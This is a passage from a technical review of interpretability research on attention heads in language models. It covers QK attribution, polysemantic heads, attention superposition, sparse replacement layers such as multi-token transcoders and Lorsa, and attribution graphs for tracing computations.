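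On the yellow prompt, they weakened a "yellow" feature and injected a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads required a stronger edit than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads, perhaps because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement.

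The same heads distinguished "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". A feature at "23" for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with the features for "5" or "6". Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. These heads therefore work on at least two kinds of statement, but the full range of properties they can check is unknown.

### The same heads on ordinary text

A head that matters on one prompt may do something else most of the time. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for examining single heads across a broad sample of text. The tool combines attention maps with QK attribution and a matching expansion of the OV circuit. The interpretability website Neuronpedia now offers it for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

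Some induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku also match tokens that are related but not identical. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The feature at "gleam" represented an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the one at the line break represented a new line after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break to the output, as a literal induction head would. Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction, because only the matching in the QK circuit is looser. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The usual induction score misses such heads because it counts only repeated tokens.

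A head in an early layer, already known for helping to measure the width of a line of text, had three unrelated behaviours:

- It attends from one line break to the previous one, which is the role that the earlier study had described.
- It attends between pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret".
- It attends between the two tokens of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776.

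To check whether these behaviours also differ inside the head, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. The researchers consider this suggestive, not conclusive, because the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that affect attention.

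When the researchers changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attributions on individual examples had suggested a rule for all years from 1000 to 1999, because they paired "1" with the three-digit ending. Attributions can correctly explain individual examples without showing the limits of the rule.

Polysemanticity also works differently in heads than in neurons. A neuron with several meanings writes in the same direction for all of them, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write in a different direction for each behaviour, so later layers can distinguish the behaviours from that head alone. A polysemantic head is therefore not evidence of attention superposition, in which behaviours are spread over several heads.

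The head that selected answers in the multiple-choice study had a more general role. None of the examples that activated it most in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, and its activations formed one continuous cloud. It also attended to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogue. In each example, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token, while the QK circuit matched a feature for "relevant content" with a feature indicating that the model was about to produce that content.

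The features differed in each case and were nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. This suggests that the head treats them as the same kind of thing, so Luger and colleagues guess that it has a single broad role. They have not confirmed this, partly because they have no description of the role precise enough to test on new text.

The last head was the hardest to understand. Its attention maps mostly involved places, people and teams, with no obvious rule. The researchers wrote 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city, versus 20% expected by chance. They call this behavior same-set suppression.

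The head's weights produce this effect. After subtracting averages, the researchers compared each country's query vector with the key vectors for cities. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 for the country's own cities and +0.01 for foreign ones. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities averages +0.17, so the QK circuit reverses its sign.

Same-set suppression also explained one puzzling example. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". QK attribution showed that the vector at "a" contained a feature for Zambia, which a map labelled only with tokens could not have revealed. An earlier head had copied the feature there from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with each of the 51 other African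 countries gave a median of 0.27.

Many of the head's other examples did not fit same-set suppression, so that rule describes only part of what the head does. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on text in general. The label "answer-selection head" was accurate for the original prompt but too narrow, and "line-width head" left out two unrelated behaviours. Interventions on one prompt can confirm what a head does on that prompt, but finding out what it does in general requires a broader sample of text.

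### Finding query and key directions without a dictionary

QK attribution inherits the errors of the SAE it uses. Lee and colleagues avoid this by finding directions in the queries and keys themselves. They choose a property, collect pairs of queries $q$ and keys $k$ that match or do not match on it, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^T \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^T \mid \text{no match}]$$

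The main singular vectors of $\Delta C$ give the directions the head uses for that property, one set for queries and one for keys.

They applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that find items of a requested category in a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, needed only one dimension. Swapping these components between the keys of two items shifted much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than the same swap in a random subspace. Some attention stayed where it was, so the head must also use other information.

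In another task, the model had to recall which box held an object, such as jam. The heads used two or three dimensions for the object's position in the order and nine or ten for its identity. Swapping both components moved most of the attention. The method needs no training, but researchers must decide in advance which properties to look for. It also performed poorly in a toy model when the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had.

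Another approach takes the directions from the head's weights. The singular value decomposition writes the QK matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, so that the score becomes

$$x_i^T M x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each piece multiplies how far the receiving vector points along $u_k$ by how far the other vector points along $v_k$. Parameter decomposition learns a different way to split the matrix. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) gives a reason to expect these singular directions to be meaningful. Among rank-one matrices with a fixed norm, the one that gives a pair of vectors $x$ and $y$ the highest score is proportional to $xy^T$. A head that learns to detect a pair of features should therefore develop singular vectors along them. This argument does not apply to heads whose function depends on most of their dimensions at once.

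Some evidence suggests that heads communicate in this way. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that earlier heads influenced the queries and values of later heads through one or two dimensions, but did not find the same for keys. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) also considers the OV circuit. In its account, information moves between two tokens when they match a pair of singular vectors in the QK circuit and the attended token has content along a singular direction of the OV circuit.

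Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use these directions to trace circuits with a method called ACC++. It starts from one head that attends to one token and asks which earlier components caused it to do so:

1. Write the residual stream at the receiving position as the sum of what each earlier component wrote.
2. Project each component's output onto each singular direction $u_k$. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
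3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, using integrated gradients, which average derivatives along a path.
4. Remove the highest-ranked signals one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

The same procedure with the directions $v_k$ finds the signals on the key side. Repeating it for each earlier head that wrote a signal produces a circuit for the prompt. The method needs no trained dictionary, and it corrects for bias terms and rotary encoding so that it can use a single QK matrix per head.

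Using the weight after the softmax accounts for competition between positions. Suppose two positions have scores of 5 and 3, so the first gets a weight of 0.88. A signal that adds 3 to both scores looks important from the first score alone, but removing it leaves scores of 2 and 0 and the same weight of 0.88. Removing a signal that adds 2 to only the first score leaves both scores at 3 and lowers the weight to 0.5. ACC++ would keep only the second signal.

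This makes the circuits much smaller. On prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary", an earlier version of the method found an average of 7,086 connections in Gemma-2 2B, while ACC++ found 215. Most of the ACC++ signals used only one singular direction.

Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from texts where it was strong. They counted a signal as interpretable if a language-model judge accepted the description as fitting such texts significantly more often than random ones. By this measure, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since a vague description could pass it, yet most signals in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, failed.

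The circuits showed that one head can do the same job in response to different signals. In GPT-2 small, a well-known head copies the name that should come next. After "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it attended to "Kelly" because earlier heads had marked that name as the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, that mark would have indicated the wrong name, and the head received more general signals about parallel structure instead. Describing it as a head that moves names is correct for both prompts but leaves out this difference.

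If an MLP wrote the signal that made a head attend, the ACC++ trace stops at that MLP and does not show what caused the MLP to write the signal.

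## Attention features spread across several heads

When several heads share a behaviour, no single attention map or OV circuit shows all of it, so the head is the wrong unit for describing it, as the neuron can be in an MLP. Researchers call the behaviour an attention feature, meaning a rule for where to attend and what information to move. In attention superposition, a layer implements more attention features than it has heads.

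A toy model that Anthropic described in January 2024 shows how this could work. The researchers generated data from five attention features, each with its own sparse attention pattern $A^f$ and sparse OV matrix $O_f$, then trained a model to reproduce the results with only two heads. The model learned a weight $m_{f,h}$ for each feature $f$ in each head $h$. A head's attention pattern is the weighted sum of the five patterns, and its OV matrix is the same weighted sum of the five OV matrices. If $m_f$ is the vector of feature $f$'s two weights, the heads together write

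$$\sum_h \sum_j \Big(\sum_f m_{f,h}A^f_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_g m_{g,h}O_g\Big)x_j = \sum_{f,g}(m_f\cdot m_g)\sum_j A^f_{ij}\,O_g\,x_j$$

The terms with $f = g$ are the correct ones. The others are unwanted, because they apply one feature's OV matrix at the positions another feature attends to. They cause the same kind of interference as overlapping feature directions, and the trained weights formed a geometric pattern much like those in toy models of ordinary superposition. With dense OV matrices, the researchers mostly saw no superposition, probably because the unwanted terms would rarely be zero.

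The toy model receives ready-made attention patterns and can give them negative weights. Real heads compute their patterns with a softmax, which never produces negative numbers. The toy model therefore shows that attention superposition is possible in principle, but not that language models use it.

### SAEs on attention outputs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane and colleagues concatenated the outputs of a layer's 12 heads in GPT-2 small, before $W_O$ maps them into the residual stream, and trained an SAE to reconstruct the resulting vector. A latent can then draw on several heads. They expected to find the same features as in the layer's final output, because $W_O$ is linear, but the concatenated vector also keeps each head's output separate.

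Each latent's decoder direction splits into 12 slices, one per head, and a head's share of the latent is the length of its slice divided by the sum of all the lengths. If one slice has length 3, another has length 1 and the rest are zero, the two heads get 75% and 25%. On a particular text, researchers can also split a latent's value before the ReLU exactly by head and source position:

$$\sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\; w_h^T W_V^h\, x_j + b$$

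Here $w_h$ is the slice of the latent's encoder direction for head $h$, and $b$ collects the constant terms. The sum shows which earlier positions supplied the information, but it takes the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ as given.

In GPT-2 small, these SAEs had between 3 and 21 active latents on average, depending on the layer, and recovered 76 to 99% of the loss caused by deleting the layer's output. Kissane and colleagues could interpret about 80% of the latents they sampled. Many were induction latents for a particular word. In a similar SAE on a two-layer model, one latent activates at the second "black" in a text such as "blackboard … black", where the model should predict "board". In a million tokens, it failed to activate on 68 matches, but on manual inspection "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them.

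They also read the ten latents with the largest share for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic. Latents that draw on several heads are better evidence of superposition than polysemantic heads are, but heads that duplicate one another could also produce such latents.

### SAEs on value vectors

An SAE can also take as input the value vectors $W_V x_j$, which hold what each head would copy from position $j$ if it attended there. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic update from April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used such SAEs to look for attention features that span layers. They chose layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. One SAE took the concatenated value vectors of all heads in both layers, and two others each took those of a single layer.

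At equal error, the two-layer SAE needed about half as many active latents as the two single-layer SAEs combined. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that attention features span layers. However, like a crosscoder, a joint SAE can save latents just because features persist in the residual stream, even if the heads in the two layers attend to different places. The result shows that the layers have much the same content available to move, but not that they share a behaviour.

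The comparison may also favour the two-layer SAE. The researchers added the two single-layer errors and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If the errors are shares of the variance, and the two layers have equal variance, the correct divisor is 2, so dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ makes the single-layer error look about 40% larger than it is.

### Multi-token transcoders

To study what moves and where it goes, Jermyn and colleagues built the multi-token transcoder. It takes the residual stream at every position before a layer and predicts either the output of that layer's attention heads or the stream after the whole layer. Each latent has three learned parts:

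1. An encoder computes the latent's activation $z_j$ at each source position $j$, as in an SAE.
2. A head-loading vector $\lambda$ combines the original heads' attention patterns into one pattern for the latent.
3. A decoder direction $d$ determines what the latent writes at the destination.

One latent therefore adds the following at position $i$:

$$d \sum_{j\le i}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_h A^h_{ij} + \lambda_0\,\delta_{ij}\Big) z_j$$

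The symbol $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so $\lambda_0$ lets a latent write to its own position, as an MLP's latents do. Suppose a latent for "plural subject" has activation 2 at "keys", and two heads attend from "cabinet" to "keys" with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. If the latent's loadings on these heads are 1 and 0.5, the combined weight is 0.7, and the latent writes $1.4\,d$ at "cabinet".

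Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the activations. A second penalty, on values that fall below zero before the ReLU, prevents dead latents.

Many of the 100,000 latents on one layer of the 18-layer model had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction latents relied mainly on known induction heads, and many had nearly identical loadings. Other latents attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that these might detect changes between tokens, much as edge detectors find changes in images.

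To test for superposition, they trained a second version in which each latent could use only one head. It usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active latents to reach the same error, and its latents more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. Latents that combine heads therefore describe the layer better. But the single-head version would also need more latents without superposition if two heads did the same job. Suppose both heads in the "cabinet" example copy the plural subject, with weights that vary independently across texts. One latent that uses both heads can approximate their total effect, while the single-head version needs two latents for the same behaviour.

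Jermyn and colleagues called the single-head result moderate evidence for attention superposition, and the overall evidence significant. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, were more cautious. They still suspected that some attention features span several heads, but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They wanted to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together.

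### Does where a head attends depend on what it moves?

The QK and OV circuits have separate weights, but the model could still use them in matched pairs, so that particular content moves only along particular routes. Jermyn and colleagues call this "coupling". If it exists, a tool that learns content and routes together should work better than one that finds the content first and then looks for a route.

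They first compared multi-token transcoder latents with ordinary SAE latents, moving each latent through the head that carried it most on a given text. The transcoder latents looked somewhat cleaner. They then used an SAE alone to determine the latents and trained a separate decoder to move each one through a single head. These latents were much harder to interpret than those of a single-head transcoder that learned both steps together. Compared with that transcoder, the SAE and decoder had slightly lower error when very few latents were active, and similar or substantially higher error otherwise.

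This suggests that the circuits are coupled, but the result could also come from using an SAE on the residual stream. Such an SAE has to represent everything in the stream, including features that no head in the layer moves, so its latents could be a poor basis for predicting attention even if every head moved the same content.

Jermyn and colleagues also looked at how many dimensions of information an attention feature moves. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if 'keep' appeared earlier and the current token is 'in', predict 'mind'". It needs only one OV dimension, while an induction feature that can copy any word needs many. Since each transcoder latent writes in one direction, a feature with many dimensions should appear as a group of latents with similar head loadings.

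If attention features came in two types, clustering their loading vectors should produce many small groups and a few large ones. The researchers clustered the vectors with k-means, varying the number of groups over several orders of magnitude. Group sizes varied smoothly and followed a power law for both the multi-token transcoder and the two-layer value SAE, which counts against two distinct types. However, a dictionary can have more latents than dimensions, so the number of latents in a group does not measure how many dimensions the group affects.

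### Wide attention replacement layers

Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried the more ambitious approach of training an attention layer that has many more heads than the original and learns its own queries and keys. The new layer takes the same input as the original and is trained to match its output. Each head should then correspond to one attention feature.

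For this to work, training has to reward simple heads. They proposed a penalty based on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values:

$$\sum_{\text{heads}}\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_{\text{nuc}}\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_{\text{nuc}}\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

Here $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are a head's QK and OV circuits. An example with all singular values equal to 1 shows why $\beta$ has to lie between ½ and 1. If one head holds two unrelated skip-trigrams, both circuits have a nuclear norm of 2, and with $\beta = 0.75$ the penalty is $4^{0.75} \approx 2.8$. Splitting them into two heads lowers the total to $1 + 1 = 2$, and it lowers the total for any $\beta$ above ½. An induction head that matches ten possible prefixes and copies ten kinds of content has a penalty of $100^{0.75} \approx 32$. Splitting it into one head for every combination of prefix and content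 would raise the total to 100, and it would raise the total for any $\beta$ below 1.

Some heads in the replacement layer implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues attribute this more to the training setup than to the idea. They found it hard to scale efficiently to large numbers of heads, and they had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible loss functions and settings. They set the approach aside for simpler experiments, though they thought it could probably be made to work.

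### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Also in 2025, He and colleagues trained a wide replacement layer with a simpler design, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v$ at the source and writes one direction $w_o$ at the destination:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^{g(h)}_{ij}\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

At each position, only the $K$ heads with the largest activations $z_i^h$ contribute to the output. Lorsa learns its own queries and keys, which determine the attention pattern and are shared by all heads in a group, where $g(h)$ is the group of head $h$. Lorsa has about 6,000 heads in 96 groups for each layer of Pythia-160M, with 64 heads active at each position, and about 32,000 heads in 256 groups for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 128 active. Training minimises only the squared error between Lorsa's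 output and the original layer's.

In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found narrower versions of several known types of head:

- Induction heads, including one for "you" and one for surnames
- Successor heads, which predict the next number in a sequence
- Copy-suppression heads, which make the model less likely to repeat an earlier word
- Attention-sink heads, which attend to the start of the text

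The Lorsa heads found in Llama-3.1-8B also include heads for arithmetic. On "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, and three other heads identify 62 in the same way. Other Lorsa heads attend from every later token in a sentence back to words about one topic, such as the presidency, which might help the model stay on topic.

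In automated description tests, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as the latents of SAEs trained on attention outputs. Of 24 comparisons, Lorsa won 6, lost 3 and tied 15.

He et al. then measured how much each original head contributed to each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M. For about half of the Lorsa heads, a single original head supplied over 90% of the output. About a quarter needed two original heads, and the rest needed three or more. However, the paper's main text reports that only about 25% span several heads. Some of this spread is probably duplication. For example, the "you" induction head draws almost equally on two original heads, both of which are induction heads.

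Another experiment suggests that combining heads matters less than the transcoder results imply. When He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's query and key weights at the original heads' values, so that each Lorsa head had one original head's attention pattern, the unexplained variance rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%. Both results can be true, because removing even a small amount of error can take many more active units.

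Lorsa has several limitations. Most of its heads were inactive, although fewer are with the initialisation that Wang and colleagues developed for SAEs on low-rank attention outputs. Among Lorsa heads, He and colleagues failed to find pairs in which one determines where the other attends, as a previous-token head does for an induction head. Because each head writes in only one direction, a behaviour such as copying any repeated word has to be split among many heads, which Luger and colleagues think may obscure a single mechanism.

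### Explaining the attention pattern

Most of these tools cannot explain why a head attends where it does, because they take the attention pattern from the original model or do not use one.

| Tool | Input | Trained to predict | Attention pattern | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | Heads' results at one position | Its own input | Already applied | What arrived |
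| Value SAE | Value vectors at one position | Its own input | Not used | What could move |
| Multi-token transcoder | Stream at all positions | Attention output or stream after the layer | Mixed from the original heads | What moved, and from where to where |
| Wide replacement layer | Stream at all positions | Attention output | Learned | In principle, also why there |
| Lorsa | Stream at all positions | Attention output | Learned, shared within groups | In principle, also why there |
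| QK diagonalization | Queries and keys | Attention pattern | Learned | Where, and why there |

For example, on the multiple-choice question about World War II, a multi-token transcoder could show that the answer came from option B. Like the earlier attribution graph, it could not show why the model chose that option.

Lorsa learns its own queries and keys, but training never compares its attention patterns with the original ones, so, like a transcoder, it could produce the right output through a different computation. Its query and key vectors also have as many dimensions as the original heads', so they are no easier to interpret. He et al. tried using fewer dimensions, but the error rose sharply.

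In QK diagonalization, Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce the attention pattern itself. One encoder turns a head's queries into features $q_k$, and another turns its keys into features $r_k$. Each query feature interacts only with the key feature that has the same number:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_k q_k(i)\, r_k(j)$$

A softmax turns the scores $S_{ij}$ into an attention pattern, which is trained to match the head's own. Restricting which features can pair makes the result much easier to interpret, because 1,000 features on each side give 1,000 interactions instead of the million that free pairing would allow.

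The method found interpretable induction features, including ones for surnames and for syllables that begin with C or K. But it could not reduce the normalised error to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. In almost every version, roughly 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect, however many others were available. When the researchers trained on all heads in a layer together, the other features tended to cancel out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them.

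They suspected that one-dimensional features were the problem and began testing features with several dimensions. Lorsa's need for high-dimensional queries and keys supports this suspicion. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still listed this as an unsolved problem, suspecting that heads with one-dimensional QK and OV circuits cannot combine to approximate every real head well. If most attention features need only two to six dimensions, researchers may be able to interpret them, but some may need almost as many dimensions as a whole head has. QK attribution doesn't require training such features, but it explains only one head's score at a time.

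### Shared queries and keys in a small model

Another response is to change the model so that it needs fewer heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains existing models further to make their attention sparse. After this training, far fewer heads accounted for 90% of the model's behaviour on a copying task in both GPT-2 and OLMo. The sparse GPT-2 also almost stopped attending to the first token from layer 5 onwards. However, a circuit in the retrained model may differ from the one in the original.

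The most direct evidence that one attention rule can span several heads comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into rank-one pieces, a method called parameter decomposition. Each piece of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ reads one direction $v$ in the residual stream and writes a different vector $u^h$ into each head $h$. The score in head $h$ before scaling is then a sum over pairs of pieces:

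$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big((u_c^h)^T R_{j-i}\, u_{c'}^h\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

Here $c$ runs over the query pieces and $c'$ over the key pieces, and $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation that encodes distance. The two outer factors are the same for every head, so one pair of pieces can implement the same rule in several heads.

In the model's second layer, one such pair made heads attend to recent tokens. Both pieces mattered on nearly every token, and their interaction was strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing this interaction from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been strong or moderate. Removing any other query piece did not noticeably change the average attention at each distance. Someone analyzing one head at a time would have found one clear previous-token head and several others that partly resembled it.

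Bushnaq and colleagues then compared what these heads copy. The heads seemed to read mostly different subspaces of the residual stream, although the evidence was weak. Several heads may therefore follow the same rule because together they can carry more information than one head.

Another pair of pieces connects verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it", mostly through a single head. The pair helps detect phrases like "it is", but also links verbs to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

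These results show that a behaviour can span several heads, but they do not establish superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues use that term only when a layer's heads share more computations than there are heads. The layer has six heads and uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, most of which have some weight in every head. But each head's queries and keys have 128 dimensions, so many pieces could share a head without overlapping.

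## Tracing one computation through all the parts

A lens, a transcoder or an analysis of a head explains one step of a computation, but most outputs depend on many steps that alternate between heads and MLPs. An attribution graph connects these steps in a single diagram for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the reconstruction errors and the most likely next tokens. Its edges show how much each node directly contributed to each later one.

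Ameisen and colleagues explain the method with an invented organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their 18-layer model continues with "DAG".

### Building the graph

The researchers first replaced all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and treated each latent active at a token position as a node. The rest of the procedure also works with per-layer transcoders or the model's own neurons.

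Next they run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and normalisation divisors, and hold them fixed. The only nonlinearity left is each latent's activation threshold. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, had already combined SAEs with transcoders to make the links through MLPs and OV circuits exactly linear.

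The transcoder's output still differs from the MLP's, so the researchers add the difference back as a constant, called an error node, at every layer and position. The rebuilt network, known as the local replacement model, then exactly reproduces all of the original's activations and its output, but only on this prompt. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.

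The edges come from the weights and the recorded numbers. Suppose latent $s$ has activation $z_s$ and writes the direction $d_s^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, and latent $t$ reads the stream through its encoder direction $e_t$. The edge between them is

$$G_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^T\, J_\ell\, d_s^{\ell}, \qquad J_\ell = \sum_{\text{paths } p} \pi_p$$

Each $\pi_p$ is a product with one factor per layer. The factor is the identity if the vector stays at the same position in the stream, and $A_{ij}\,W_O W_V$ if a head carries it from position $j$ to position $i$. The product also includes the fixed normalisation divisors. If a latent for "Digital" has activation 2, a head with attention weight 0.5 carries its vector to the last position, and $e_t^T W_O W_V\, d_s$ is 0.6, this path contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A latent's value before the threshold is the sum of all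 the edges into it.

In the "DAG" graph, the main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Latents for each word feed latents that promote its first letter in the right position in the acronym, and these feed latents that promote "DAG" as a whole.

The full graph is far too large to read, since even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

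$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The calculation ignores signs, so inputs of +3 and −3 both count as influential even though they cancel.

People still have to do part of the work by hand. Three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them into one box because only the letter D mattered here. Such groups are hard to avoid with large dictionaries. For example, no single latent was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during".

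### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, so it needs to be tested separately against the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this by changing latents in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened, the size estimates remained, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, with the last digit one would get from adding 9 to 9. But reversing the latents for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

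These experiments are weaker evidence than they look. With attention fixed, changing a latent is almost bound to change whatever it feeds directly, because the edge was computed from the same weights, so only the later effects test the graph. The researchers also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often needed changes much larger than switching a latent off. A broader check over 20 prompts is more reassuring. They switched off every latent in the graph, and the effect on later latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted.

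### What the graphs leave out

A graph built with fixed attention weights misses every effect that works by changing where a head attends. In the "DAG" graph, "National" has almost no influence, and the researchers suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns. For the "Aunt Sally" and multiple-choice prompts, the graph omits the step one most wants to understand. The interventions don't reveal it either, because they use the same fixed patterns.

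The graph also omits inactive latents. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the "can't answer" latents are off. Researchers can find these inactive latents by comparing the prompt with one about an invented name, but only if they already suspect what to look for.

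Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they published are successes, so a reader who sees only those will overestimate how often the method works.

### Cutting every path to one head

QK attribution can explain why a head attended to a position, but only once we know which heads carried the information along an edge. Finding those heads is difficult with transcoders because an edge can pass through many heads in succession. At each attention layer, the information can either stay in the stream or pass through one of the heads. With 12 heads per layer, two latents separated by five attention layers have $13^5$, or 371,293, possible paths between them, before counting the positions at which the information could stop on the way. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of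 layers, even with a cross-layer transcoder.

Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to make every edge pass through at most one attention layer:

- Replace each attention layer with a multi-token transcoder, whose latents already combine heads within that layer.
- Train an SAE on each attention layer's output and add its latents to the graph beside the transcoder's.
- Train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between latents in adjacent layers.

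They chose residual-stream SAEs because error nodes dominated the graphs built with multi-token transcoders or attention-output SAEs. Those two designs reconstruct what each layer writes, and their errors add up in the stream. If ten layers each add an independent error with a squared length of 1, the stream's error has a squared length of about 10. A residual-stream SAE starts from the model's true state at each layer, so its error does not include those of earlier SAEs.

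Edges between adjacent layers then split into a part that stays in the stream, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that passes through attention. For a source latent $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target latent $t$ at position $p_t$, the contribution of head $h$, called its head loading, is

$$L_h = z_s\, z_t\,\big(d_t^T\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)\, A^h_{p_t p_s}$$

Suppose the activations are 2 and 1, and two heads both attend to the source with a weight of 0.9. If the factor in parentheses is 0.5 for one head and 0.1 for the other, their loadings are 0.9 and 0.18.

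When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand". An earlier graph had edges from latents for smallness to latents for largeness, but it didn't explain the reversal. Kamath and colleagues used the loadings and QK attribution to explain it, and found that a limited set of heads carried these edges. Weakening the "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to output synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

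With this choice, links through MLPs are no longer linear. They depend on derivatives at one point and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Paths also become longer, because a feature that persists through ten layers now needs ten nodes. The SAEs keep errors from adding up in the stream, but errors still add up along a path. If each of the ten nodes receives 10% of its input from an error node, only about 35% of the influence at the end of the chain can be traced to its start.

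### Complete replacement models

Another response is to replace both the MLP and attention layers with sparse ones. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, uses transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa, the layer of many narrow heads that He and colleagues developed, for attention. The group calls the result a complete replacement model. Information that moves between positions must pass through a Lorsa head, which is a node in the graph, so no edge contains a hidden chain of heads. Transcoders replace the MLPs, so links that would have passed through an MLP stay linear.

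Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that anyone can generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on the website Neuronpedia. Their example is the circuit that leads from Dallas to Austin, the capital of Texas. Researchers had previously traced this circuit without attention nodes, but the new graph includes Lorsa heads alongside transcoder latents. For each Lorsa head, the site lists the query and key features, singly and in pairs, that contributed most to its attention. A user can therefore follow the recall of a fact through both MLPs and attention in one diagram and investigate why each head attended where it did. Lin, Chanin and Hanna present the graph as a demonstration and do not test it with interventions.

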